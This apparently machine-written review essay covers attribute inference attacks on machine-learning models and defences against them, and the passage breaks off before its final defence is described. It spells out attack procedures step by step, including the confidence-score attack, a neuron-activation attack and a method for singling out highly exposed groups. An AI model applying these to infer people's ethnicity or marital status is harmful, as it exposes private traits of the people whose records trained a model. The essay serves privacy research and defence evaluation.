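# Defending Against Attribute Inference: Perturbing the Training Data Versus Modifying the Model's Outputs or Structure

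## How a model gives away a private attribute, and where a defence can act

An attribute inference attack uses a machine-learning model to work out a private fact about a person. The attacker already knows some facts about that person, such as age, occupation and income, but lacks another, such as marital status, ethnicity or a genetic marker. The attacker infers the missing fact by querying the model or inspecting its internals. This can work even if the model's makers didn't intend it to predict anything private. A model that predicts income can reveal marital status because marital status helped it predict income.

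Hospitals, banks and shops train such models on personal records, and many then sell or publish access to the models. They can make the attack harder in two broad ways. A data-side defence changes the training data before the model learns from it, by resampling, removing, adding, distorting or replacing records. A model-side defence instead changes the training objective, the structure of the network or the outputs that users see. Which defence helps depends on how the model reveals the private attribute.

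### The parts of an attack

The idea dates from a study of warfarin, a blood thinner used to prevent strokes. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, and medical researchers had published formulas that predict it from genes, age, height and similar facts. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used such a formula to infer a patient's genotype. Their attacker has the formula, some of the patient's background and the patient's stable dose. The attack lists every complete record that fits the known facts and runs each one through the formula. It weights each record by how common its values are and how well the predicted dose matches the real one, then guesses the genotype with the largest total weight. The guess was right up to 58% of the time, against 36% for guesses made without the model.

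Later attacks have the same parts. A person's record consists of the known attributes *v*, the sensitive attribute *t* that the attacker wants, and the true label *y*, the real outcome that the model is meant to predict (the dose, or whether income is high). The target model takes *v* and *t* and returns a prediction of *y*. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) introduced two widely used attacks that both require the true label. To infer marital status from an income model, for example, the attacker must already know whether the person's income is high.

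The last part is the attacker's access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees the model's predictions and a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to a predicted class. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the prediction. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the model's internal values. Some services also return an explanation, a list of how much each input counted towards the prediction, which can leak more than the prediction itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through explanations, describes work by Duddu and Boutet in which race or sex could be inferred better from explanations alone than from predictions, across four datasets and four families of models. The attribute leaked even when it was in neither the training data nor the queries, because other columns acted as proxies for it. The obvious first defence, deleting the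 sensitive column, is therefore incomplete.

### Neighbouring attacks

Papers use the term "model inversion" for different attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues gave that name to their genotype attack, and many papers still use it for attribute inference. Others use it for a later attack from Fredrikson's group, which rebuilds a typical face from a face-recognition model. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, also distinguishes model inversion, which produces a generic picture of a class, from data reconstruction, which produces something close to an actual training example.

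In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even this can be harmful if everyone in the data had the same disease, because it reveals a person's diagnosis. Property inference targets a property of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction, describes the early version of this attack, in which the attacker trains many stand-in models and then a classifier that infers a property of the training set from a model's internals.

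"Attribute inference" also has an older meaning that involves no target model. In the social-network studies that *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2019) reviews, the attacker trains their own classifier to predict a user's private attribute from public ratings, page likes and friends. The attacker exploits the public profile, so changing somebody else's model would not prevent the attack.

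A defence against one of these attacks may do little against another. Mehnaz and colleagues point out that face reconstruction works better on models that predict well, because they have captured what each face looks like. In their tests, however, attribute inference worked far better on people with high incomes, even though the target model performed worse on that class.

### How the attacks work

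The most direct method tries every value of the missing attribute and compares the results. Mehnaz and colleagues call their version CSMIA, for "confidence score-based model inversion attack". The attacker fills in each possible value of *t* in turn, leaves the rest of the record alone, and checks each prediction against the true label. The guess then follows one of three rules:

- If only one value produces the right prediction, choose that value.
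- If several values do, choose the one with the highest confidence score.
- If none does, choose the one with the lowest confidence score, on the reasoning that the model should be least sure of a mistake when the rest of the input is true.

An invented record describes a 46-year-old accountant with a degree who works 45 hours a week and has a high income. When the attacker fills in "married", the model returns "high income" with a confidence of 0.81. With "single", it returns the same answer at 0.64. Both answers are right, so the second rule applies and the attacker guesses "married". If the model had instead wrongly returned "low income" both times, at 0.70 for "married" and 0.85 for "single", the attacker would use the third rule and again guess "married".

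For a model with only two possible answers, the three rules all choose the attribute value that gives the true label the highest probability (0.81 against 0.64 in the first version, 0.30 against 0.15 in the second). These numbers are all probabilities of an income, not the probability that the accountant is married. The attacker's only evidence is the gap between them, which is 0.17 in the first version and 0.15 in the second.

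Withholding scores does not stop the second attack from Mehnaz and colleagues, LOMIA ("label-only model inversion attack"). The attacker queries the model as before but keeps only the records for which exactly one value of the sensitive attribute gives the right prediction, and takes that value to be the person's. The attacker then trains a second model on these records to predict the sensitive attribute from the known attributes and the true label, and applies it to everyone, including the people whose own records were ambiguous.

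On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, a decision tree trained on 35,222 people gave 9,263 clear cases, and the value the attacker recorded was right for 7,254 of them, or 78%. The second model was trained on all of these cases, including the wrong ones, and still matched CSMIA. Income accounted for 90.4% of its feature importance, so removing nine of the other attributes had little effect on the attack. However, the attacker needs true labels for a whole set of records, while CSMIA needs the label for only one.

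With white-box access the attacker can skip the output. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, start from the observation that some neurons in a network respond more strongly to people who have the sensitive value. Their attacker holds some other records in which the value is known, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in the sensitive value, such as "Hispanic", in every one of these records, whether or not it is true, and run them all through the network.
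2. For each neuron, measure the correlation between its activation and the truth.
3. Keep the ten most correlated neurons.
4. Run the target person's record through the network with the same value filled in, and average the ten activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and weighted by their correlations.
5. If the average passes a threshold, name the person as having the sensitive value.

A single neuron is weak evidence of a private attribute. In a network trained on Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures, the best neuron had a correlation of 0.39 with Hispanic ethnicity. Ten neurons together gave a usable signal, better than a hundred did. The calculation doesn't use the true label.

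| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker must already have |
|---|---|---|
| CSMIA | Predicted label and confidence score | The person's known attributes and true label |
| LOMIA | Predicted label | Known attributes and true labels for a whole set of records |
| Neuron attack | Activations inside the network | The person's known attributes, and other records in which the sensitive value is known |

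Work since then has mostly reduced what the attacker needs or moved to new kinds of data. Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023), in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, designed a black-box attack that required less knowledge than any before it and performed about as well. *Taipan* (2026) extends the idea to graphs (records joined by links, as in a social network) without querying the victim's model.

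### A link in the population, or a memory of the person

The gap between 0.81 and 0.64 can arise in two ways. One is that high earners are more often married than low earners, so a model that learns to predict income will raise its estimate for anybody whose record says "married". The other is that the accountant's own record was in the training data with "married" in it, and the model fits that record better than a version with one field changed.

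Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, tested the first explanation by varying the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label. They trained a model on each of 19 training sets drawn from census data and 19 from hospital data, with correlations ranging from zero to 0.9 in strength. The CSMIA and LOMIA attacks improved steadily once the correlation passed about 0.2 in the census data and 0.3 in the hospital data, whether it was positive or negative. When the researchers strengthened the correlation among women and weakened it among men, the attacks got better on women and worse on men. An attacker can use black-box queries alone to find groups with a wide confidence gap and target them.

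In the test that Mehnaz and colleagues ran on the Adult decision tree, CSMIA's guesses nearly followed the rule that high earners are married and everyone else is single. It guessed "married" for all but 95 of the 8,773 people with high incomes, and for only 230 of the 26,449 others. Anyone who knew people's incomes and this pattern in the general population could have applied the rule without the model. A fair test of an attack therefore compares it with an imputation baseline, which is a guess made from other data without the target model.

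Mehnaz and colleagues designed CSMIA with the second explanation in mind, memorisation of the true records in the training data. Yet their attacks worked equally well on people from the same population whose records were not in that data. At least for those models, the attacks seem to have succeeded mostly because of the population link.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the standard way of separating the two. Draw a person at random, either from the training data or from the general population, hide the sensitive attribute, and let the attacker guess it. The attacker's advantage is

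Pr(correct guess, person in the training data) − Pr(correct guess, person from the population).

A population link helps with both groups and cancels out. What remains is memorisation, and it depends on overfitting, the tendency of a model to make smaller errors on its training data than on new data. For a linear model and a sensitive attribute with two equally common values, Yeom and colleagues derive the advantage exactly:

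½ [erf(τ / 2√2σ_S) − erf(τ / 2√2σ_D)]

Here τ is how far the prediction moves when the attribute changes, σ_S and σ_D are the typical sizes of the model's error on training records and on new records, and erf is the error function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If τ = 4, σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2, the attacker guesses the attribute correctly for 97.7% of the people in the training data and 84.1% of the people outside it, an advantage of 13.6 percentage points.

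If a defence removes all the overfitting, so that errors on the training data also rise to 2, the advantage falls to zero. The attacker still guesses the attribute correctly for 84.1% of people, whether or not they are in the training data, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Memorisation of a single attribute is also hard to exploit. One natural attack tries each possible value and uses a membership inference attack to judge which version of the record was in the training data. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, explain why this tends to fail. The candidate records differ only in the unknown attributes, so they are all close to the true record, and membership attacks can distinguish a training record only from records some distance away. These attribute attacks gained almost nothing over the population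 trend, even against heavily overfitted classifiers. When Zhao and colleagues accepted guesses that were close to the truth, the attacks did much better, and they improved further as overfitting grew. Yeom and colleagues had more success inferring exact values, but against regression models, which predict a quantity such as a dose.

Memorisation does occur. The warfarin attack was 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, in addition to a much larger gain in accuracy for both groups. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) studies models that fill gaps in time series. It detects memorised records by comparing a model's reconstructions with those of a reference model that has not memorised them.

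Some researchers count only memorisation as a privacy breach. They regard revealing a population trend as science, and hold that nobody has a right to stop others from learning that high earners tend to be married. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the trend is already public. Where it is not, they argue, the model gives the attacker knowledge that makes guesses about individuals more accurate, and a person harmed by a correct guess has no reason to care whether it came from memorisation or a trend. Their argument seems right for anyone choosing a defence, though it makes the task harder.

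Attribute inference is harder to defend against because many standard measures act only on memorisation. *Securing AI Systems* recommends much the same measures for attribute inference as for membership inference: regularisation, which discourages overfitting, and differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of outputs only slightly. Neither is aimed at a trend that thousands of records share. Removing individuals from the training data has the same limitation. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed people and retrained the model, most of those people stayed exposed.

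A defence can also weaken the trend without preventing memorisation. For example, rebalancing the records so that married and single people earn similar amounts does not stop a large network from memorising the records that remain. The trend also helps make the model accurate, so suppressing it may reduce task utility, which is how well the model does its intended job.

### Before, during and after training

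A defender can step in at three moments, and different people are often in charge of each.

A data-side defence changes the records before training, so whoever holds them can apply it even with no say in how the model learns. Mehnaz and colleagues, for example, trained their target models on BigML, a commercial service with one-click training, where a customer who relies on the default settings controls little besides the data. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of defences against property inference, judged changes to the data easy to adopt because most projects already process their data before training. But not every method for cleaning data suits this purpose, since making a dataset safe to publish is a different goal from training a safe and useful model on it. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020) discusses GAP, in which a "privatizer" alters a dataset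 while a simulated adversary tries to infer the private values from it, and notes that its designers meant it for publishing data.

During training, whoever runs the training code can add a penalty for leaking the attribute or change the network's structure. These changes shape the model's internal values, so training is one of the two points, along with the data, where a defence might work against an attacker with white-box access. Such a defence requires retraining the model, which an organisation that bought its model may be unable to do.

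After training, an operator can round, perturb or withhold the model's outputs without retraining it. *Robust Privacy* (2026) keeps the prediction provably the same across a neighbourhood of similar inputs, so that a wider range of attribute values fits the answer the attacker sees. An output filter protects a model only if attackers can't run the model without it. The warfarin formulas were published, so anyone could run them directly. The filter also has to change an output that the attack uses, so adding noise to confidence scores does nothing against LOMIA, which doesn't use them.

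The people described in the records usually control none of the three, though they can sometimes refuse to contribute their data. According to Jayaraman and Evans, refusing can prevent an inference that depends on memorisation, but it does nothing against one that depends on a population link, because the model can learn the trend from the other records.

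## How to test a defence before trusting it

A defender who has changed the data or the model needs to know whether the change worked. Running one attack before and after is not enough. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's accuracy from 80% to 65%. The drop means little if anyone could guess the attribute 70% of the time without the model, if a slightly different attack still reaches 80%, or if the model no longer does its job. A sound test has five steps:

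1. Fix what the attacker has: the kind of access to the model, the known attributes, the true label if the attack needs it, and the outside data, meaning other records in which the sensitive value is known.
2. Measure the imputation baseline. Train a predictor of the sensitive attribute on the outside data alone, and record how well it guesses.
3. Attack the undefended model with the strongest attack that this access allows.
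4. Attack the defended model with an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.
5. Compare defences at settings that give equal task utility, such as the same accuracy on new records.

The gap between the second and third results is what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. A defence can remove at most this gap, because an attacker can always ignore the model and do as well as the baseline.

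### What an attacker can guess without the model

Suppose that half of 1,000 people are married, half have high incomes, and the correlation between marriage and income is 0.4. When both attributes split the population evenly, the correlation equals the share of people in whom the two agree (married with a high income, or single with a low one) minus the share in whom they disagree, so the shares are 70% and 30%. An attacker who knows everyone's income and guesses that high earners are married and the rest are single will be correct for 700 of them.

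The simple rule uses no model, only a general pattern that the attacker might have read in a newspaper. If an attack that queries a model trained on these people's data reaches 72%, the model has added two percentage points to the rule's 70%, though 72% may look far better than a coin toss. Anyone able to run CSMIA or LOMIA already has the true labels that the rule needs.

A stronger baseline uses all the known attributes. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of an attack that infers the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attack has revealed nothing about anyone in particular. The baseline also needs a good predictor, because a weak one makes the baseline too low and the model's leak look too large. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, in a 2026 survey of attacks on synthetic tables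 that is also titled *SoK*, point out that filling in missing values and inferring private ones are the same task with different motives, so a better method for one is also better for the other.

The advantage defined by Yeom and colleagues cannot replace this baseline, because it only compares attacks on people in the training data with attacks on people outside it. Francis concludes from the warfarin attack's small advantage that the original researchers misjudged the risk. That follows only if memorisation is the only risk that matters, because the attack used the dosing formula for patients both inside and outside the training data.

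Comparing with outsiders is still useful because it shows which kind of leak a defence has to stop. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which tests synthetic data, sets aside a group of records for this comparison and never shows them to the attacker. The *SoK* on synthetic tables found that two datasets could expose outsiders equally yet differ eightfold in how much they had memorised.

### Choosing a measure

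Plain accuracy misleads when one value of the attribute is much more common than the others. In a social survey dataset that Mehnaz and colleagues attacked, 19.8% of people said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Guessing "no" for everybody is about 80% accurate but identifies none of the people who said yes. When the attribute has more than two values, accuracy can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In a test by Jayaraman and Evans on census records with seven racial categories, always naming the most common one was right 78% of the time, while CSMIA, an attack that ignores how common each value is, was right 6% of the time.

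Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the attacker's accuracy for each value of the attribute. Guessing "no" for everyone in the survey scores 0% on those who had watched such a film and 100% on those who had not, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

Balanced accuracy still describes an attacker who must guess about everyone, but a real attacker may only want a short list of people who almost certainly have the sensitive value. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people on that list who do have it. If an attacker names 100 people as Hispanic and 64 are, the PPV is 0.64. PPV should be reported with the length of the list, because it usually falls as the attacker names more people, and with the share of the whole population that has the sensitive value, which is the PPV expected from naming people at random.

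Attacks that make predictions about only a few targets are easy to overlook. Francis therefore combines PPV with recall, the share of targets for whom the attacker chooses to make a prediction, and also uses a stronger baseline. In tests on moderately anonymised tables, the combined measure detected a risk in more than a quarter of the attacks where the older approach had found none.

Attack success rate difference (ASRD) is an attack's accuracy on the most exposed group minus its accuracy on the least exposed. Kabir and colleagues introduced it to judge balanced correlation, a defence that resamples the training data. ASRD measures how evenly the risk is spread, not how large it is. If an attack is 80% accurate on men and 60% on women, the ASRD is 20 points. Raising the attack's accuracy on women to 80% would reduce the ASRD to zero without protecting anyone, so an evaluation should also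 report the accuracy on the most exposed group.

### How much the model adds

Jayaraman and Evans give the clearest measurement of the gap between attack and baseline. They attacked a neural network that they had trained on 50,000 hospital records from the Texas-100X dataset. Their attacker received 10,000 of the training records with ethnicity removed and had to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so picking patients at random would give a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.28. They then varied how many outside records the attacker held.

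| PPV for the 100 patients named | 5,000 outside records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack plus imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack plus imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 outside records, the model made no clear difference, since the white-box attack's lead of 0.02 was smaller than the 0.04 to 0.05 variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking names at random, while half the names on the white-box attacker's list were correct.

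Both attacks in the table combine evidence from the model with the imputer's guess. Without that guess, the black-box attack scored 0.28, the same as chance, however many outside records the attacker had, and the neuron attack scored between 0.47 and 0.52. When the researchers instead combined the neuron attack with imputation by multiplying the two scores, an attacker with 500 outside records reached 0.62, which matches imputation alone with ten times as much data.

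The kind of outside data matters as well as the amount. When the 5,000 records came only from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where a smaller share of patients is Hispanic, imputation fell from 0.62 to 0.44. A defender could conclude from these experiments that the model needs no defence if they assume a well-informed attacker, but that it does need one if they assume a poorly informed attacker.

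Researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Kabir and colleagues argue that outsiders can rarely get data that matches a private training set, so the realistic baseline is imputation from mismatched data. Married and single people were about equally common in the Adult census data they used to train their model. When one of the two groups made up only 10% or 20% of the outside data, imputation was less accurate than CSMIA, which reached 70%, whether the attacker had 100 or 5,000 outside records. Francis instead gives the baseline predictor every original record except the target's. No real attacker would have that much data, but Francis wants to measure how much could be inferred about the target if they had never contributed data.

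The realistic baseline seems the better guide for choosing a defence, because it reflects what releasing the model would change. But it requires guessing what attackers know, which is easy to get wrong. Testing with several amounts of outside data, some of it skewed, keeps the result from depending on one assumption.

The same experiments show why a comparison with people outside the training data can't replace the baseline. After Jayaraman and Evans trained the hospital model with differential privacy, the neuron attack's PPV was only 0.01 higher for patients in the training data than for others, yet it was 0.22 higher than the PPV of imputation from 50 records.

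### The people an average hides

Even a model that doesn't help the attacker on average can expose particular people. In one run with 5,000 outside records, Jayaraman and Evans found 76 patients to whom the imputer gave a probability below 0.30 of being Hispanic, but whom the neuron attack scored above 0.90. Of these, 41 were Hispanic, and an attacker without the model would have guessed wrong about all of them. The averages of 0.62 and 0.64 do not reveal these cases.

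An attacker can also look deliberately for groups with a wide confidence gap, without any outside data. For marital status and income, the method that Kabir and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. Query the model with each person's record twice, once with "married" filled in and once with "single", and keep the records for which both predictions match the true label.
2. Plot each remaining record as a point, with its confidence score for "single" on one axis and for "married" on the other.
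3. Within each group, such as an occupation, fit one straight line through the high earners' points and another through the low earners'.
4. Measure the angle between the two lines. If marriage makes the model much surer of a high income and being single makes it much surer of a low one, the lines point in different directions and the angle is wide.
5. Rank the groups by this angle and attack only those at the top.

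A nested version combines several attributes. For each attribute, it selects the groups with the widest angles, up to about half of all records. It then attacks the people who fall into this exposed half on every attribute. On the Adult dataset, the attributes were occupation, type of work, race and sex.

| Accuracy on Adult | Everyone | Chosen 10%, by occupation | Chosen 10%, nested groups |
|---|---|---|---|
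| CSMIA | 70% | 82% | 87% |
| Imputation, matching outside data | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| Imputation, mismatched outside data | 65% | 65% | 69% |

An attack's overall accuracy can hide a group that is much more exposed than everyone else. If an attack is 87% accurate on one tenth of the people and 68% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 70%. A defence that protects only the majority could lower that figure by several points and leave that tenth of people as exposed as before.

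These results are plain accuracies, and marital status is easy to guess in a group where nearly everyone is married. The imputation attackers also chose their own target groups, so results in the same row may describe different people. Still, the nested attack was nine percentage points more accurate than imputation with ideal data, which black-box attacks had seldom beaten in tests by Jayaraman and Evans. On Texas-100X, the nested attack was right about everyone in the most exposed 1% of records, but the researchers had sampled that data to make correlations much stronger in some groups than in others. They left the correlations in Adult unchanged, so Adult is the better guide to ordinary data.

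### Common faults in published tests

Four faults make a defence look better, or an attack look worse, than it is:

- There is no baseline, so every correct guess counts as a leak.
- The attacker is fixed, and uses the same attack on the defended model as on the undefended one.
- The results are averages only.
- The defences have unequal utility, so one may seem more private only because its model has learned less.

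Without a baseline for comparison, even a national statistics office can misjudge an attack. In 2021 the US Census Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, argued that the published tables of the 2010 census were highly vulnerable because an attack on them could infer people's race and ethnicity. Francis recounts that guessing the majority race and ethnicity of each person's census block gave better results than the attack.

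The best evidence on the other three faults concerns membership inference. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leak by a factor of about ten. One defence, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones but keeps the classes in the same order. This defeats an attack that reads the scores but not one that uses only the predicted label. LOMIA exploits the same weakness in attribute inference.

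Adapting can be simpler than switching attacks. If a defence reduces CSMIA's accuracy to 30% on an attribute with two values, an attacker who knows this can reverse every guess and be right 70% of the time. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a warning sign.

Aerni and colleagues show what averages can conceal by describing a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anybody else. It passes the usual tests, and its score improves as the evaluator adds more people. Real models have a milder version of the problem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a strong attack on an undefended model identified 4% of the training images overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

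Finding the most exposed record this way took 20,000 trained models. Planting "canaries", artificial records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, takes fewer. For an undefended image model, photographs with wrong labels work well as canaries, and 64 models were enough. Mislabelled records are exposed through memorisation, so attribute inference that relies on a population link would need different test cases. Possible test cases are people like the 41 patients in the hospital data, whose sensitive value the imputer gets wrong and the attack gets right.

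The comparison of utility was equally unfair, because none of the five original evaluations included a differentially private model with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned one to match the other defences, at 88% or more, by adding so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. It still resisted their attacks better than all five defences. That ranking may not hold for attribute inference, where the population link matters more, but matching the models' accuracy before comparing their privacy is sound practice for any attack.

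### Do these attacks identify anyone with certainty?

Some researchers think the threat is overstated. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to learn about her neighbour Neil from a model. She finds that a record matching what she knows of him was in the training data. Unless that data covered the entire population, the record could belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data did cover everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding him there. She can then be sure of his income only if everyone who matches his description has about the same income.

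Domingo-Ferrer treats attribute inference as a series of membership tests, one for each possible value of the attribute, so it has the same weaknesses as those tests. He concludes that defences with serious drawbacks may often be unnecessary, and notes that differential privacy with a meaningful guarantee can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

*Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) sets five conditions for an attack to be a real threat. The attack must be able to disclose something sensitive that population statistics don't already reveal. It must work on a model that isn't overfitted and is accurate enough for someone to deploy. It must be affordable, and at least 95% of the people it flags as members of the training data must be members, even if only 10% of the candidates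 are. None of the prominent attacks reviewed in the paper met all five conditions.

The 95% condition is hard to meet. An attack that finds 4% of members with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% fails it, because if a tenth of the candidates are members, only about 82% of those it flags are members. But the same calculation gives 99% for the most exposed image in the tests by Aerni and colleagues, which their attack found 99.9% of the time. The sceptics could still object that the attack takes too much computation because it requires training many extra models.

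Part of this argument doesn't apply to targeted attribute inference. CSMIA and the neuron attack don't test for membership, so it doesn't matter whether the training data covered the whole population or whether Neil was in it. The group-targeting attack also needs no extra models, only queries. But it requires the other attributes and true labels of a large set of people. The sceptics could fairly say it's implausible that many attackers would know this much, though an employer or insurer might.

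The sceptics are right that the attacker can't be certain. At 87% accuracy, the nested attack on Adult is wrong about roughly one person in eight, and anyone in the group could deny the attacker's guess. But a lender or employer who acts on an uncertain guess can still harm someone, and the people it is wrong about may be harmed too.

The sceptics also demand that an attack reveal more than population statistics do, which is the same test as the imputation baseline. By that standard, the attack on Adult by occupation is a threat if the attacker's only alternative is mismatched outside data (82% against 65%), but adds nothing if the attacker has matching data (82% against 82%).

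## Rebalancing, removing or randomising training records

The simplest data-side defences edit a table of personal records before anyone trains a model on it. A defender can delete records to weaken the link between the sensitive attribute and the label, delete the records of the people whom an attack exposes most, or randomly falsify the sensitive attribute. The effectiveness of these defences depends mostly on how they change the link between attribute and label across the population, because the CSMIA and LOMIA attacks mostly exploit that link.

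### Evening out the correlation between groups

Kabir and colleagues designed the balanced correlation defence (BCorr) against their own group-targeting attack. They had found that attacks work best on groups in which the sensitive attribute and the label are strongly correlated, so BCorr brings every group down to the correlation of the least exposed one:

1. Choose a known attribute that divides people into groups with unequal risk, such as sex or state.
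2. Calculate the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label within each group, and rank the groups by its strength.
3. Keep every record from the group with the weakest correlation.
4. Sample records from each of the other groups so that their correlation matches the weakest one.
5. Train the model on the records that remain.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 men, half of them married and half with high incomes, and the correlation between being married and having a high income is 0.4. Then 350 are married high earners, 350 are single low earners, 150 are single high earners and 150 are married low earners. If the correlation among women is 0.1, the defender can match it by keeping 183 men from each of the two larger cells and all 150 from each of the smaller ones. The correlation among the remaining 666 men is (366 − 300) / 666, or about 0.1. This removes the other 334 men,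 a third of the total, from the training data.

For a group like this, with both attributes evenly split, going from a correlation of *c* to a weaker one of *c′* keeps a share (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c′*) of the records. Kabir and colleagues also give cell sizes for an uneven sensitive attribute. If a group of *n* people has equal numbers of high and low earners, and *m* single people for every married one, a correlation of *c* requires

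single high earners = √m (√m − c) n / 2(m + 1)

single low earners = √m (√m + c) n / 2(m + 1)

and married people make up the rest of each income half. With *m* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and *n* = 1,000, the formulas return the 150 and 350 of the example.

Kabir and colleagues tested BCorr on Texas-100X and on Census19, a set of 2019 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $90,000. They measured the ASRD, the gap in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups.

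| Data and groups | ASRD under CSMIA, before → after | ASRD under LOMIA, before → after | Model accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, by sex | 12.52 → 2.06 | 14.97 → 3.59 | Men 73.2% → 73.9%, women 78.2% → 77.9% |
| Texas-100X, by sex | 12.12 → 0.94 | 14.45 → 2.48 | Men 72.5% → 74.7%, women 74.1% → 74.4% |
| Census19, 51 states | 22.94 → 10.93 | 26.75 → 7.58 | 73.2% → 74.0% |
| Texas-100X, 10 patient-status groups | 17.27 → 7.34 | 20.54 → 4.26 | 75.1% → 75.2% |

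The gap between the sexes almost disappeared, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Results on Census19 were similar for networks with two, three or four layers, as expected of a defence that acts on the data. For comparison, the researchers also tried a fairness constraint during training, which left the CSMIA gap on Census19 at 11.45 points.

Kabir and colleagues report that BCorr used 66.67% of the original training data in the tests by sex. In a related test on Census19, they set the correlation at 0.4 for one sex and 0.1 for the other. Lowering a group's correlation from 0.4 to 0.1 leaves exactly 66.67% of its records, so the reported figure may describe only the more exposed group, the one that started at 0.4. If the other group was the same size and lost no records, the model still had five sixths of the data.

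The gap across 51 states fell by only about half under CSMIA, but part of what remained may be noise. The attack tests used at most 1,000 people per state. With 500 to 1,000 people per state, an attack's measured accuracy varies by about two percentage points from chance alone, and the best and worst of 51 measurements would typically differ by about eight points even if every state were equally vulnerable. An ASRD over many small groups should therefore be compared with the gap expected from chance.

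### Who counts in the score

Readers can learn little about protection from the gap without knowing whether the researchers attacked everyone in the original data or only the people whose records BCorr kept. Kabir and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but they define ASRD using the model's training data, which after BCorr means the kept records. Their published instructions for repeating the experiment name the groups and measures but do not specify whether the attack included people whose records BCorr removed.

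The numbers also suggest that the attack was run only on the kept records. The rule that high earners are married and everyone else is single is right for about 70% of men when the correlation is 0.4 and about 55% of women when it is 0.1, a gap of 15 points. LOMIA's gap on the undefended Census19 model was 14.97 points, so the attack seems to have behaved much like the rule.

Downsampling to 0.1 weakens the link between marriage and high income without reversing it. Among the men kept, 183 high earners are married and 150 are single. Based on marital status alone, a model trained on these records would give a high income a probability of 0.55 for "married" and 0.45 for "single", compared with 0.70 and 0.30 on the full data. CSMIA uses only which probability is larger, and downsampling doesn't change that.

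If the attack still follows the rule after BCorr, its score depends entirely on who is counted:

| Men attacked | Number | Rule is right about | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by BCorr | 666 | 366 | 55% |
| Discarded by BCorr | 334 | 334 | 100% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

If the men scored were only those who were kept, the attack would do no better on men than on women. If everyone were scored, the gap would stay at 15 points. The reported gaps of one to four points fit the first possibility much better, but they don't prove it, because the model's other inputs and the randomness of training may outweigh a link this weak in determining the model's answer.

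BCorr discards only people who fit the pattern, so the rule is always right about them. A real attacker won't skip these people just because their records are missing from the training data. Anyone evaluating BCorr should therefore attack all the original records and report results separately for kept and discarded people.

### What BCorr leaves in place

Even on the favourable reading, BCorr evens out the risk without removing it. It aims to match the correlation in the least exposed group, so that group gains nothing directly. If the correlation is 0.40 among men and 0.35 among women, BCorr discards about 8% of the men's records and leaves both groups almost as exposed as the men were before.

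The results by state show that BCorr protected people in the most exposed state, where CSMIA's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.9%. Subtracting the ASRD from these figures puts the least exposed state at about 51% before and 52% after, so BCorr narrowed the gap by protecting the most exposed state, not by exposing the others. But 62.9% is still well above the 50% expected from random guessing, and higher than chance variation between states would explain.

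BCorr also balances only the attribute that the defender picks. Kabir and colleagues argue that this will usually help groups defined by other attributes too. For example, if women are more exposed than men mainly because many of them are nurses, a highly exposed group, then weakening the correlation among nurses should also protect women. That is plausible, but their tests measure the gap only on the attribute used for rebalancing. Men as a whole can have a correlation of 0.1 while male managers have one of 0.4, and the nested attack searches for such subgroups.

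Both test datasets were large enough for the researchers to set the correlations themselves by sampling, with equal numbers of high and low outcomes and equal numbers for each value of the sensitive attribute. They did not test BCorr on Adult. BCorr did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it may do so on smaller or less tidy data.

### Duplicating records instead of discarding them

A defender who can't spare a third of the data can duplicate the people who break the pattern. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026), propose a defence of this kind called VESL. It has four steps:

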